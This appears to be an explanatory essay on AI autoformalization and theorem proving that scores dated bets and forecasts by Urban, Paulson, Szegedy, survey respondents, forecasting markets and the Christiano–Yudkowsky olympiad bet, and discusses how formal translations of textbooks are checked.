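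Logic textbooks pose a subtler version of the problem. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes a pipeline in which an agent must decide, before writing any Lean, whether each concept in the book is part of the language or an object of study. The word "and" can become Lean's own "and" or a symbol inside a formula that Lean treats as data. Only the second choice allows theorems about formulas, such as the theorem that every formula has an equivalent in some standard form. An agent that makes the first choice might produce a statement that looks similar but has almost no content.

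### How people check translations

Shafto manages a research programme on AI and mathematics at DARPA, the American defence research agency. In *Autoformalization and the future of math and science*, he observes that the successes of 2025 still relied on translations that people had checked or corrected.

For a single famous theorem, the check can be nearly mechanical. According to a package description on Reservoir, the registry of Lean packages, somebody first writes a short file that states the theorem using only definitions from Lean's main library. A tool called the comparator then confirms that the long proof establishes exactly that statement from the standard axioms. Anthropic used a comparator for Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement was already in the library. Anyone can read the statement, because it mentions only whole numbers and their powers. A faulty definition deep inside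 the 13 million lines could make an intermediate theorem misleading, but it couldn't change the meaning of the final theorem.

A textbook has no such final statement. Readers want the definitions and theorems themselves, so someone has to compare the formal version of each with the book. The projects do this in several ways.

Human review is the most reliable check and the slowest. *Beyond the Library* describes a system that shows experts each formal statement next to the passage it came from. Reviews can also go out of date. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026), on formalizing probability lecture notes, treats a review as void if anyone has since changed the source passage, the Lean statement or a definition that the statement relies on. The Bender–Knuth example shows why the condition on definitions is necessary.

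Using a language model as the reviewer is much cheaper, and Gloeckle and colleagues ran nearly 6,800 mathematical reviews this way. They found that the reviewers set a high standard, and they spot-checked key statements themselves. But the reviewers were the same model as the writers, so both may misread a passage in the same way. Urban had ChatGPT choose and assess 30 major results from his topology project, although ChatGPT had written most of the formalization. Its assessment of every result was at least partly positive, but Urban warns that the assessment may be wrong in various ways.

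A third approach, which Szegedy had suggested, is to translate the formal statement back into ordinary language. The system MerLean does this so that a person who can't read Lean can compare the two versions. The approach works only if the second translation is accurate, and a model that can infer the intended theorem may well write that instead of what the Lean code states. Shafto proposes deriving consequences from the formal statement and checking whether they agree with those the literature gives for the informal one. That would catch the faulty map, because according to the book the result is always a tableau.

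Few studies measure how often translations fail, and the existing figures are old or come from isolated competition problems. About three quarters of the translations by Wu and colleagues contained some error in 2022, and at least a fifth of DeepSeek-Prover's statements were wrong in 2024, even after filtering. For the textbooks formalized in 2026, Gloeckle and colleagues say only that they have a high degree of confidence and that individual statements may still be unfaithful. Bryant and colleagues evaluate their formalization of topology qualitatively. They note that the agent defined a topology as Munkres does, which makes the result easier to compare with the book but incompatible with Isabelle's existing topology.

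### Scoring the textbook bet

Urban was right in substance but far too cautious. Twelve years into his 25-year bet, agents had formalized every numbered result in the general topology chapters of a standard textbook and every target in a graduate combinatorics book. They had also proved them all, which the bet didn't require. Urban now calls the 25-year estimate "conservative" and says he began to expect success sooner after the neural translations of 2018. He was less accurate about the method. He had expected researchers to develop a translator from texts paired with their formal versions, but the agents that succeeded were general language models with access to a checker.

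As worded, the bet is still open. It concerns master's-level textbooks as a class, and the few books that researchers selected are not a representative sample. Munkres may not count, since Gloeckle and colleagues describe the topology work as undergraduate. If "will be parsed" means that somebody must actually have parsed the books, the work has barely begun. Gloeckle and colleagues estimate that between 1,000 and 10,000 textbooks underlie modern research. Formalizing them at $100,000 each would cost between $100 million and $1 billion. Statements without proofs should cost far less, since only 85 of some 30,000 agents in their project were assigned to draft statements.

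The other open question is whether half of the translations would really be correct. Half sounds like an easy target for systems that can formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, but errors in definitions multiply. If a theorem rests on d definitions and each is right with probability q, independently of the others, then all of them are right with probability

$$q^d.$$

If such a theorem depends on 20 definitions and each has a 2% chance of being wrong, all 20 will be correct for 67% of theorems. At an error rate of 3.5%, the share falls to 49%, just under Urban's threshold. These figures assume that errors are independent, which they are not, and mistakes are most likely to be noticed in the definitions an author uses most, so the true share in the 2026 projects is probably well above half. Still, a team could believe in good faith that nearly all its definitions were right and fall short of the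 threshold.

A modest study would settle it. Somebody other than the developers would draw 40 master's-level textbooks at random from university reading lists and fix the system and its instructions before the draw. The system would translate each book without further help. Experts would then judge ten randomly chosen statements per book, following every definition down to the existing library, and would count a statement as correct only if everything it rests on is correct too. If the 400 judgements were independent, the margin of error would be

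$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{400}},$$

or at most five percentage points, where p is the share of correct statements. Statements from the same book share definitions, so the real margin would be somewhat wider, which is the reason for using many books and only a few statements from each. The translations that failed would be worth publishing as well, since they would show whether the remaining errors come from missing libraries, from diagrams, or from definitions like the one that turned 122 into 121.

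## The dated bets and stated limits scored one by one

Urban, Paulson and Szegedy made several claims besides the textbook bet that are definite enough to score. The two about Fermat's Last Theorem date from 2021 but are included because Urban offered a bet on one of them.

| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Position in October 2026 | As worded | In substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban, 2014 | In the 2014 setting, programs will prove 60% of the top-level theorems in Mizar and Flyspeck | 2024 | 58.36% on held-out Mizar theorems; 66.4% on a library related to Flyspeck | Narrow miss on Mizar, not shown on Flyspeck | Right |
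| Urban, 2013 and 2014 | The same for 80%, on the same hardware and library versions | 2033 in the interview, 2034 in the bet | 80.7% of Mizar, but with human help and no overall time limit | Open | Plausible, perhaps a few years late |
| Urban, 2014 | Programs will correctly parse half of the top-level statements in master's-level textbooks | 2039 | A few books formalized | Open | Right, far too cautious |
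| Urban, 2016 | A program on 2016 hardware will prove the well-ordering theorem in one day from the earlier Mizar facts and proofs | February 2036 | Not yet scored | Open | Open |
| Urban, 2021 | Fermat's Last Theorem will have a formally verified proof | 2050 | Done in September 2026 | Right | Right, far too cautious |
| Urban, 2021 | A machine will find a proof of it without a human proof to follow | 2070 | The 2026 proof followed a human one | Open | Open |
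| Paulson, 2016 | A computer has no hope with problems like finding 100 consecutive composite numbers | None | A prover made a closely related construction in 2020 | Wrong | Wrong, though the prover had help |
| Paulson, 2016 | No program could prove the well-ordering theorem "in any amount of time" | None | Listing all proofs would reach it eventually | Wrong | Open |
| Paulson, 2016 | AI has accomplished "nothing that resembles insight or creativity" | None | Provers find shortcuts, and an AI has solved open problems | A remark about the past, so later results cannot refute it | No longer true |
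| Szegedy, 2019 and 2020 | Human-level mathematical reasoning within a decade | July 2029 or July 2030 | Gold-medal olympiad scores, textbooks formalized | Open | Date plausible, route half right |

### 60% by 2024

At his 2014 talk in Paris, Urban offered to stake up to 10,000 euros on three bets. The outline of the talk, *Inductive and Deductive AI over Large Formal Libraries*, has a slide headed "Betting (putting money where my mouth is)". According to Jakubův and colleagues, a team that included Urban, the 60% bet was that by 2024 programs would prove 60% of the top-level theorems in both libraries "when using the same setting as in 2014". The same paper reports the result, but Urban can hardly have picked the number to fit it, because *Clarification of Skepticism* (Urban, 2021) mentions his "40/60/80%" goals in March 2021, six months before the experiments ended.

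In the 2014 setting, used in the MizAR 40 experiment, the program had to choose its own premises, and all its methods together could use at most 420 seconds of processor time per theorem.

Jakubův and colleagues used the same version of the Mizar library. They randomly assigned 90% of its theorems to training, 5% to development and 5% to the final test, so the two smaller sets had 2,896 theorems each. They then built a schedule of 95 short runs, most of them two seconds long. Each run combined a prover, a list of premises and often a learned guide. To avoid a schedule that suited only the theorems they had tuned it on, they repeatedly split the development set in half, built a schedule on one half and tested it on the other.

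The final schedule proved 1,749 of the development theorems, or 60.4%, and 1,690 of the held-out ones, or 58.36%. Only the second figure counts towards the bet, because the team had picked the schedule for its results on the development theorems. Reaching 60% on the held-out set would have required 48 more proofs. The margin of error for a sample this size is about 1.8 percentage points, so the true rate for the whole library could be just over 60%.

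The hardware was also better than the bet allowed. The graph networks ran on a server with four graphics cards, and the 420-second limit counted only time on the ordinary processors. Jakubův and colleagues call this their main caveat but not a major issue, since decision trees and the Vampire-based Deepire also did well without graphics cards. Their figures suggest that the cards added a few percentage points. With decision trees as the only learned guide, the best combination proved only 55.59% of the development theorems, even though the team chose it after seeing the results.

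The 2014 MizAR 40 experiment also restricted its rankers to learning from proofs that came earlier in the library than the theorem being tested. A random split removes that restriction, and nearly all the rankings in the new schedule were made without it. Jakubův and colleagues say that the old rule "slightly weakens" the learners. In their comparison, one naive Bayes ranker placed the premises a held-out theorem needed at position 87 on average without the rule and 93 with it. The effect is small, but the schedule fell short of 60% even without the restriction.

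The evidence for Flyspeck is indirect because it comes from a different library. Jakubův and colleagues point to TacticToe, which by 2018 had proved 66.4% of a HOL library in 60 seconds per theorem and 69% in 120 seconds. TacticToe works inside HOL4, a proof assistant closely related to HOL Light. It learns from human proofs and its own which command to try on a goal and how likely the resulting goals are to lead to a proof, so it doesn't need to translate the goal into a prover's simpler logic. But the bet was about Flyspeck, which Urban lists separately from HOL4 in his 2022 slides. Jakubův and colleagues also concede that TacticToe benefited considerably from commands that experts had written for the library, especially on theorems that need induction. TacticToe's results still make it likely that 60% was within reach on Flyspeck too.

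The paper's conclusion is headed "AI/TP Bet Completed", but the wording in its text, "largely completed", is fairer. Urban was slightly wrong on the bet's literal terms for Mizar but right about the rate of progress. The automatic success rate had risen from 40.6% to 58.4% by 2021, three years before the deadline, and the best single method could prove about as much in 30 seconds as the whole 2013 combination had proved in 420 seconds. About half of the rise needed no learned guidance inside the prover. With the new premise lists, the standard version of E proved 49.38% of the development theorems, though it also ran on newer processors than in 2013.

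### 80% by 2034

Urban has bet on reaching 80%, but some people think he has already claimed it. In *Percentage of Mizar theorems solved*, Rute (2024) quotes his own remark saying so and the corrections he received. Mario Carneiro recalled that 80% was a prediction. Lasse Blaauwbroek pointed out that the figure Rute had in mind, 75%, relied on premises chosen by people. Urban then explained by email that the 80% bet was for fully automatic proofs within the old limit of 420 seconds. He wrote that it falls due in 2034 and that "anybody can still bet me".

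That same week, a new paper raised the 75% to 80.7%. Jakubův, Janota and Urban (2024), in *Solving Hard Mizar Problems with Instantiation and Strategy Invention*, started from the 14,163 Mizar theorems that no prover had managed and proved 3,021 of them with cvc5, a solver of a different type from E and Vampire. It replaces the variables in general facts with particular terms and then looks for a contradiction among the resulting variable-free statements. For the lemma about inverses, the solver would assume inv a = inv b and a ≠ b. From the fact inv(inv x) = x it would produce

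$$\mathrm{inv}(\mathrm{inv}\,a) = a, \qquad \mathrm{inv}(\mathrm{inv}\,b) = b.$$

Since inv a and inv b are equal, so are their inverses, which gives a = b and the contradiction.

The hard part is deciding which terms to try. A program called Grackle searched for good settings among about 10³⁵ combinations, and later among 10⁵⁸. Three week-long runs produced 143 strategies. The best one solved 14.3% more of the hard problems in ten minutes than cvc5's best competition strategy. Rewriting the problems in an equivalent form or changing the premises led to more proofs.

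The 80.7% includes every theorem that any system has ever proved, often with premises from the human proof and with no limit on failed attempts, so it is not comparable to the bet's 80%. Time also matters, because under the bet all methods have to share 420 seconds. In a comparable test with one strategy, cvc5 solved almost 50% more problems in 600 seconds than in 60, whereas E solved only 11% more.

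On the bet's own terms the latest figure is still 58.36%, and whether it can reach 80% by 2034 depends on how one extends the trend. The rate rose by about 18 points in the eight years from 2013 to 2021. At the same number of points per year it would reach 80% around 2031. But the easy theorems go first, so it may be more realistic to assume that the *unproved* share shrinks by a constant factor. It fell from 59.4% to 41.6%, and it reaches 20% when

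$$0.594\left(\frac{0.416}{0.594}\right)^{t/8} = 0.2.$$

This gives t ≈ 24 years from 2013, or about 2037. Two data points aren't enough to choose between these extrapolations, and the deadline falls between the dates they give.

Language models might beat both extrapolations, and researchers have already run some on Mizar, though for other tasks. In 2020 Urban's group trained GPT-2, an early language model, on the whole library and used it to suggest intermediate claims for harder theorems. It produced 33,100, of which ENIGMA proved about 9,000. Some were false, including "every differentiable function is increasing". *AIProver* (2026) reports an experiment in which the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash tried to translate 39,123 Mizar statements. Of its formal versions, 24.1% compiled, and an automatic judge accepted about half of those as faithful, or 12% of the total. A stronger model, Claude Opus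 5, produced versions that compiled for 88% of a set of Mathlib statements. The two runs are hard to compare because they used different models and libraries, and neither measures how many Mizar theorems a language model can prove.

A current coding agent might well prove more than 80% of the Mizar library. That would confirm Urban's expectation in substance, but it wouldn't win the bet as worded unless the agent could work within seven minutes on 2014 processors. GPT-f already used about an hour of GPU time per theorem in 2020. The test would also be flawed, because the library has been public for decades and the training data of a model trained on the web may include the proofs.

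### The well-ordering theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem

On 11 February 2016, Urban said he would be willing to bet that within 20 years a program "running on today's hardware" would prove the well-ordering theorem in one day, given all the earlier Mizar facts and their proofs. The earlier facts are those that come before Grzegorz Bancerek's proof in the library, which Urban pointed to. Two days later he added that this proof uses the Tarski–Grothendieck axioms rather than the usual axioms of set theory, but that this probably didn't matter for the debate.

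Friedman asked how the estimate would change if the program received only a fraction p of those facts. Urban didn't give a number. He said he could imagine programs like Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician, an early program that proposed concepts and conjectures, developing the theorem from the bare axioms, but that "one wild bet seems enough". The value of p greatly affects what the bet would show. If the library states the main lemmas about well-orderings just before the theorem, a hammer might combine them routinely, the kind of gap-filling Paulson had always thought possible, whereas with p close to zero the program would have to invent those lemmas.

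The bet has more than nine years to run. Anyone who wants to score it early could start with the list that Jakubův and colleagues published of the 43,717 Mizar theorems that provers had solved by 2021. If the theorem is on the list, they would still need to repeat the proof on 2016 hardware, without giving the prover the list of premises from Bancerek's proof. Urban didn't say how many machines the program may use, or whether it may have learned from anything besides Mizar. The second omission matters more now than it did then, because a language model will have read many textbook proofs of the well-ordering theorem and could satisfy the wording by reconstructing one in Mizar, which would be little evidence that it can find a proof.

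Only one bet in the table is clearly won. In March 2021, Urban bet that Fermat's Last Theorem would be formally verified by 2050. He called the bet "quite conservative" and said the verification could come quite a bit sooner if formalization became easy. Anthropic's agents finished it 24 years before the deadline.

Urban also estimated that by 2070 a machine would prove the theorem automatically, starting from the axioms and only as much number theory as it needs, and discovering everything on the way. He considered this much harder than what Wiles did, because Wiles "knew a lot already". The agents of 2026 followed a written exposition of Wiles's argument, so their success has little bearing on this estimate. Urban called such guesses much more speculative than his percentages for Mizar and Flyspeck.

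### A hundred composite numbers and one large prime

Paulson doubted that a computer could give a constructive proof that there are 100 consecutive composite numbers. As worded, this was wrong from the start, because a program can find such a run just by testing numbers. The more interesting claim is that no program would think of using a factorial, which is the idea behind the general construction.

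The prover ENIGMA came close to that in April 2020 with its proof that every natural number n has a prime above it. The proof uses the number n! + 1 and, like the run from 101! + 2 to 101! + 101, relies on n! being divisible by every whole number from 1 to n. Let p be a prime factor of n! + 1. If p were at most n, it would also divide n!, and so it would divide their difference, 1. No prime divides 1, so p is greater than n.

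(The number n! + 1 needn't be prime itself. For n = 5 it is 121, or 11 × 11.)

ENIGMA found n! + 1 by combining two facts from the library. The first is that if m divides a and m is not 1, then m doesn't divide a + 1. The second is that if j is not 0 and is at most n, then j divides n!. The prover matched "m divides a" with "j divides n!", which set a to n! and gave a statement about n! + 1. Its network only had to select formulas worth combining, and the matching then produced the factorial. In 2016 McAllester had asked for a network that proposes the factorial itself, so ENIGMA's proof doesn't quite meet that request.

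Jakubův and colleagues think this indirect way of finding a term is better suited to new situations, because a language model that writes the term directly relies on having seen the trick before. They also expect the two methods to help each other, since a combination that keeps working can become a direct guess.

Replacing the first fact with "if m divides a and b, then m divides a + b" and applying the same kind of matching gives the statement that j divides n! + j. A prover would still have to identify these numbers as consecutive and choose n = 101, but matching would produce the central idea. ENIGMA's proof is therefore very close to what Paulson ruled out.

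The prover did have considerable help. It started from 328 selected facts, and the team's earliest published proofs, including this one, used premises from the human proofs, so a person had probably already decided that factorials were relevant. Paulson had said machines were good at finding the right way to combine facts from a library, which is arguably what ENIGMA did here, but he had put the limit at "perhaps a dozen" facts. This proof used 38 and ran to 83 steps. A later one, about the values of an inverse trigonometric function, ran to 619 steps and used 83 facts, which the program had found among 1,025 candidates.

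ENIGMA's proof has no bearing on Paulson's restated test, a mathematician's instant sense that "prime numbers don't behave like that". Paulson's recent slides are better evidence, since they list noticing that a claim might be false among the uses of language models.

### "Nothing that resembles insight"

Paulson's remark about insight described what AI had accomplished by February 2016, so no later result can refute it. It can still be tested as a limit by asking which later results at least resemble an insight.

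Some of the Mizar proofs do. One theorem in the library says that if a prime m divides the Fibonacci number $F_n$, where n is also prime, then m divides no smaller Fibonacci number. The human proof takes 122 lines and uses induction, and the provers couldn't reproduce it. The premise ranker instead picked out an earlier lemma,

$$\gcd(F_k, F_n) = F_{\gcd(k,n)}.$$

If m divided both $F_n$ and $F_k$ for some positive k below n, it would divide their greatest common divisor. Because n is prime, gcd(k, n) = 1, so that divisor is $F_1 = 1$, which m cannot divide. A mathematician who saw this shortcut replace 122 lines would call it a good idea. The program found it by ranking thousands of facts and searching, without understanding why it is elegant. Whether it counts as insight therefore depends on whether one judges the result or the process.

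Proposing something new to prove is a harder test. GPT-2 suggested for Mizar that a finite group G is commutative if it has a normal subgroup N whose elements commute with everything in G and the quotient of G by N is cyclic. Two algebraists confirmed that this is true, even for infinite groups. The proof is short, since every element then has the form $g^k z$ with one fixed g and some z in N, and any two such elements commute. ENIGMA, the team's best prover, could not find it at the time. So a language model could make a sensible conjecture in 2020, but this one is a standard textbook exercise and hardly a discovery.

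Thibault Gauthier's program QSynt searches for short programs that generate a given sequence of numbers. Given the first ten primes, it found a rule based on the Lucas numbers 1, 3, 4, 7, 11, 18 and so on, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Under this rule, x is prime exactly when x divides the x-th Lucas number minus 1. For example, 5 divides 11 − 1. Above 1, the rule first fails at 705, which is 3 × 5 × 47. The pattern was surprising and nearly correct, but QSynt had no way to detect that it might fail. That ability is what Paulson meant by a sense of plausibility, which he illustrated with n² + n + 41. QSynt also found a correct rule, Wilson's theorem, under which a number n above 1 is prime exactly when it divides (n − 1)! + 1.

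All of this was mathematics that people already knew, and olympiad problems have known solutions too. Open problems are a better test because they have no published proof to recall. Early in 2026, Scientific American reported that an AI had solved several "Erdős problems", from the many questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. That is strong evidence against Paulson's limit if the problems were really unsolved and the AI supplied the main idea.

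Both conditions need checking in each case. A question can remain on a list of open problems because nobody noticed that an old paper answers it, or because few people tried. The human contribution is also hard to judge from outside, even with a formal proof, which would show only that the answer is correct. Scientific American notes that start-ups have recruited high-profile mathematicians. Such people can steer a system towards a promising problem or recognize the one good attempt among many.

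In 2021 Friedman proposed distinguishing major from minor "intellectual jumps". He thought technology might manage the minor ones, along with the bookkeeping, but saw no evidence that it could simulate the major ones. This is more useful than a single line between insight and brute force, since anyone would call the shortcut for Fibonacci numbers a minor jump. But Friedman didn't say how to tell the two kinds apart. His one concrete example was the jump from the axioms of set theory to a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which he himself called ridiculously extreme. Anyone defending the limit can therefore classify each problem as minor once it is solved, much as Chow predicted in 2016.

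Paulson's remark is therefore out of date on any ordinary reading of "resembles". Machines have proposed constructions, shortcuts and conjectures that people would credit to insight if a student had produced them. Solving selected problems does not refute the accompanying remark that the technology "doesn't replace a mathematician".

### Szegedy's decade

Szegedy's ten-year forecast of human-level mathematical reasoning, by which he meant the level of the best human mathematicians in most established areas, has at least two and a half years left. The gold-medal scores of 2025 are for school mathematics, and the formalized textbooks and the Fermat proof followed arguments that people had already written. The Erdős problems come closer but are a selection of questions that suited the machine. A proper test would give recent, unpublished problems from many fields to both an AI and leading specialists.

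The 2029 date, though, looks much more plausible than it did when he proposed it. In 2019 no program could turn ordinary mathematical prose into formal statements on a useful scale, and by 2026 agents were formalizing whole textbooks. People's role in such projects has also narrowed towards giving high-level direction, as Szegedy predicted. Bryant and colleagues estimate that about 83% of the interaction with their agent was automated, and that people stepped in mainly to correct unhelpful tendencies, such as choosing the easy goals first.

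Szegedy expected a system to learn to translate mathematics into formal language first and become a strong problem solver very soon afterwards. Part of that happened, because AlphaProof trained on about a million problems that another model had translated. But the models that reached gold in July 2025 with proofs in prose used no formal translation. They learned to solve problems directly from text, and they reached gold four months before Urban began his topology project. General models of the same kind later formalized books on a large scale.

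His more technical proposals fared worse. In the textbook projects, a model writes out formulas and corrects them, an approach he had thought unlikely to succeed. The projects do not use the page images he proposed as the main input, or his exploration aimed at vectors. The exact system he described would probably have lost to a general language model. He was right that ordinary mathematical text would be the main source of knowledge, that general methods would overtake hand-made ones, and that a proof checker could guard against wrong results. A bet placed on his date in 2019 would now be in a good position.

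Urban's newest forecast is bolder than Szegedy's. In his January report on the topology project, Urban wrote that it was "quite possible" that most reasonably written mathematics textbooks and papers would be automatically formalized in 2026. Bryant and colleagues quoted this in April and said their results supported it. With less than three months of the year left, the published projects cover a handful of the thousands of books in use. Urban's 2014 and 2021 bets on formalization were too cautious, but this forecast seems too optimistic, at least about how soon people would pay for the work and check it.

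## What the record says about forecasting AI in formal domains

Urban's bets on formalization seem less cautious compared with what other researchers expected. In May and June 2016, a team led by Katja Grace surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of the 1,634 they contacted replied (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*). Two of the survey's 32 tasks were mathematical. One was to do as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition. The other was to come up with and prove theorems good enough for the top journals, routinely and without help. The combined forecast gave AI an even chance of achieving the first task within 33.8 years, by 2050, and the second within 43.4 years, by 2059.

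Seed-Prover 1.5 solved all but one of the 2025 Putnam problems, though it took longer than contestants are allowed. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked only when a task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. By that definition, the Putnam task was probably feasible by 2025, about 24 years earlier than the survey forecast.

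The forecast dates depended on how the question was asked. Some respondents named the year by which AI would have a given chance of doing a task, and others gave the chance that it could do the task by a given year. For the Putnam, the median time to an even chance of success was 35 years in the first group and 50 in the second. But both groups expected the two mathematical tasks to take longer than any other, including writing a bestselling novel.

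The same researchers were not too pessimistic about AI in general, at least at first. Levermore (2023) checked all 32 tasks in February 2023 and judged that machines had done ten, while the forecasts implied about nine. He gave the forecasts a Brier score of 0.21, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (0 is perfect, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25). The score would have been worse if the experts had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, or to come 1.5 times as soon. The forecasts placed both mathematical tasks later than February 2023, and machines had done neither by then.

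### The crowd and the tournament

In early 2022, the community estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad on 26 December 2032. A second estimate, which gave more weight to forecasters with good track records, was April 2035. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Part of the gap comes from the question's wording, because Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) sets requirements that OpenAI's and Google's winning systems would not have met. But by February 2025 the median on the same question had moved to April 2026, so most of the original error came from misjudging the technology.

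A 2022 tournament collected forecasts from 169 domain experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and scored the forecasts afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning an olympiad gold by July 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. For the score that AI reached on MATH, a set of competition problems in ordinary language, superforecasters gave a probability of 9.3% and domain experts gave 21.4%.

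Being good at forecasting in general did not help with this question. The superforecasters did worse than the experts, and the weighted Metaculus estimate was further off than the unweighted one. But across all 38 resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Most of those questions were about slower-moving subjects, where expecting little change is usually right.

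### Eight per cent against sixteen

The best-known bet on machine mathematics came out of a broader argument about how AI would progress. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had been at the 2008 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), expected AI to improve fairly smoothly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought sudden jumps more likely. They looked for a question they disagreed on that would be settled soon. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge, at less than 8%. Yudkowsky's estimate was at least 16%. He had already said that he would not insist on the Challenge's open-source rule, which he called a "foolish little real-world obstacle".

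One way to score such forecasts is by surprise, measured in bits. If someone gives an event the probability p and it happens, the surprise is −log₂ p. A fair coin landing heads has a surprise of one bit, and three heads in a row have a surprise of three. For the two men,

$$-\log_2 0.08 \approx 3.64, \qquad -\log_2 0.16 \approx 2.64,$$

so the gold medal favours Yudkowsky by exactly one bit. Had no AI won, the difference would have been

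$$\log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84} \approx 0.13$$

in Christiano's favour. He worked out both numbers in advance and rounded the second to an eighth of a bit.

The same calculation for other forecasts made in 2022 gives:

| Forecaster | Probability of gold by 2025 | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2.3% | 5.44 |
| Christiano | 8% | 3.64 |
| Domain experts in the tournament | 8.6% | 3.54 |
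| Yudkowsky | 16% | 2.64 |
| Early price on a prediction market | 40% | 1.32 |

The last row is from Manifold, a site where people mostly bet play money. A trader who commented on Christiano's post had just pushed the price down from 58% to 40%. He thought it should be lower still, but stopped partly because the money would be locked up for years. Since one person could move the price that far, it doesn't tell us much about what a crowd believed, even though it turned out to be the most accurate forecast.

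One bit is very little evidence. Someone who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, or 67% to 33%, if the only question is which of them gives better probabilities. And one bit is the most this bet could have yielded. If 8% was the right probability, a bet on these terms brings Christiano on average

$$0.92 \times 0.13 - 0.08 \times 1 \approx 0.04$$

bits. If 16% was right, it brings Yudkowsky about 0.05. It would therefore take 20 to 25 independent bets of this kind before either man could expect to be a single bit ahead.

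Even two to one may be too much. One reader of the post suggested a factor of 1.05, since neither man had studied the subject much. Christiano largely agreed, saying the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's and tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, with almost no trend to extrapolate. He expected a gold medal to change his views on AI much more than his opinion of Yudkowsky, perhaps raising his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

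Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four contests. Under the rule he set for choosing that problem, it was normally the sixth, but it was the third if the third was combinatorics and the sixth was algebra, as in 2024. AlphaProof solved the sixth problem that year but not the third. In 2025 the hardest problem under the rule was the sixth, and none of the gold-level systems solved it. As Christiano expected, no AI solved the hardest problem in any of the four contests, though he admitted that his rule for choosing it was imperfect.

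Another commenter, a former olympiad silver medallist who had served on the jury of a harder contest, pointed out in 2022 that one of the two forecasts could come true without the other. In some years, he wrote, a program could score 35 points on the five easier problems without being remotely able to solve the sixth. He was thinking of dedicated solvers for geometry and equations. The 2025 winners fitted that pattern, but two of them were general language models.

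### How the bet ended

Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* would pay out if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. It stood at 45% days before the 2025 contest. After OpenAI's announcement on 19 July, one commenter on Christiano's post thought the result was close to a win for Yudkowsky but didn't yet count. The market then settled as "yes", with Christiano's confirmation. Letting the loser concede avoided a dispute over whether the proofs had to be in Lean.

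Other questions about the same contest had different answers. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) settled as "no" on 29 July, because it required that some members of the public be able to run the system. Willison quotes OpenAI as saying that its model was experimental and that it planned to release nothing as good at mathematics for several months. Polymarket, where people bet real money, tied its question to the IMO Grand Challenge and a separate prize. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* records about $1 million in trading volume, with late trades that priced a "yes" at a tenth of a cent. The Grand Challenge had apparently lapsed by then, so half of that question depended on a committee that was unlikely to announce anything.

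Each of these verdicts is correct under its own rules, so scoring all "forecasts of an AI olympiad gold" against July 2025 would mark some traders wrong even though they read the rules correctly.

### Why the dates were late

One explanation is that a machine can practise without limit wherever it can check its own answers. AlphaProof and Aristotle fit this well, but Levermore's scoring doesn't, because computer games also give a program a score after every attempt. By early 2023 he counted StarCraft, Angry Birds and the full set of Atari games as unmet, and the even-odds dates for the first two had passed. He counted as met good answers to questions with no definite answer, which no program can mark mechanically. He noted that AI had advanced faster than expected in text and code and more slowly in games and robotics. Laboratories may have lost interest in those games, so the comparison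 isn't decisive. Urban's record raises a further difficulty, because he had understood the value of automatic practice since at least 2013 and still set 2039 as his date for textbooks.

A better explanation is that progress came from outside the field, through general language models. If so, forecasters should have underestimated AI on many unrelated tests, and in the 2022 tournament they did. Besides MATH and the olympiad, the tournament covered MMLU, which tests knowledge of many subjects, and QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long passages. Across the four, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups had also expected green hydrogen to be cheaper by 2024 than it was, and far more carbon dioxide to be captured from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

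That clustering also limits what we can learn from the four results. Multiplying the experts' advantage on each test gives odds of about 65 to one that they were the better forecasters, but this assumes the tests were independent. If better language models decided all four, the results are closer to a single observation.

Knowing about language models did not guarantee a good forecast either. Christiano had worked on them at OpenAI and still gave 8%. He guessed that most AI academics would agree with him, while a commenter thought that most people in deep learning would give more than 16%. Szegedy and Selsam made better forecasts after they changed their minds in response to the models, in 2020 and 2023.

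A third suggestion is that forecasters underestimated how much computing power would be available. Respondents to the 2016 survey thought that it mattered. Their median estimate was that AI would have made half as much progress over the previous decade if computing had become only five times cheaper, instead of 20 times. But the survey had no question about how much computing power laboratories would buy in future, so it doesn't show whether respondents expected too little. The olympiad result is also ambiguous, because Christiano had said beforehand that an early gold would be evidence for engineering effort over slow, smooth scaling.

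Finally, experts may have extrapolated from the progress of their own methods. Urban's bets are the clearest example. He was nearly right about Mizar, where he had measured the trend himself, but far too cautious about formalization, where the progress came from a different method. Extrapolation itself was not the mistake, since individual forecasters in the tournament did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, and even the median of all their forecasts did not clearly beat it.

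Forecasters can do well when they have trend data for the right method and are predicting only a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey that included FrontierMath, a collection of extremely hard problems with automatically checkable answers. OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to 24%. The median forecast for 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of computer security skills, the same group expected 62% and AI reached 82%. That miss and Manifold's 45% just before the olympiad are reasons not to trust short-range forecasts too much.

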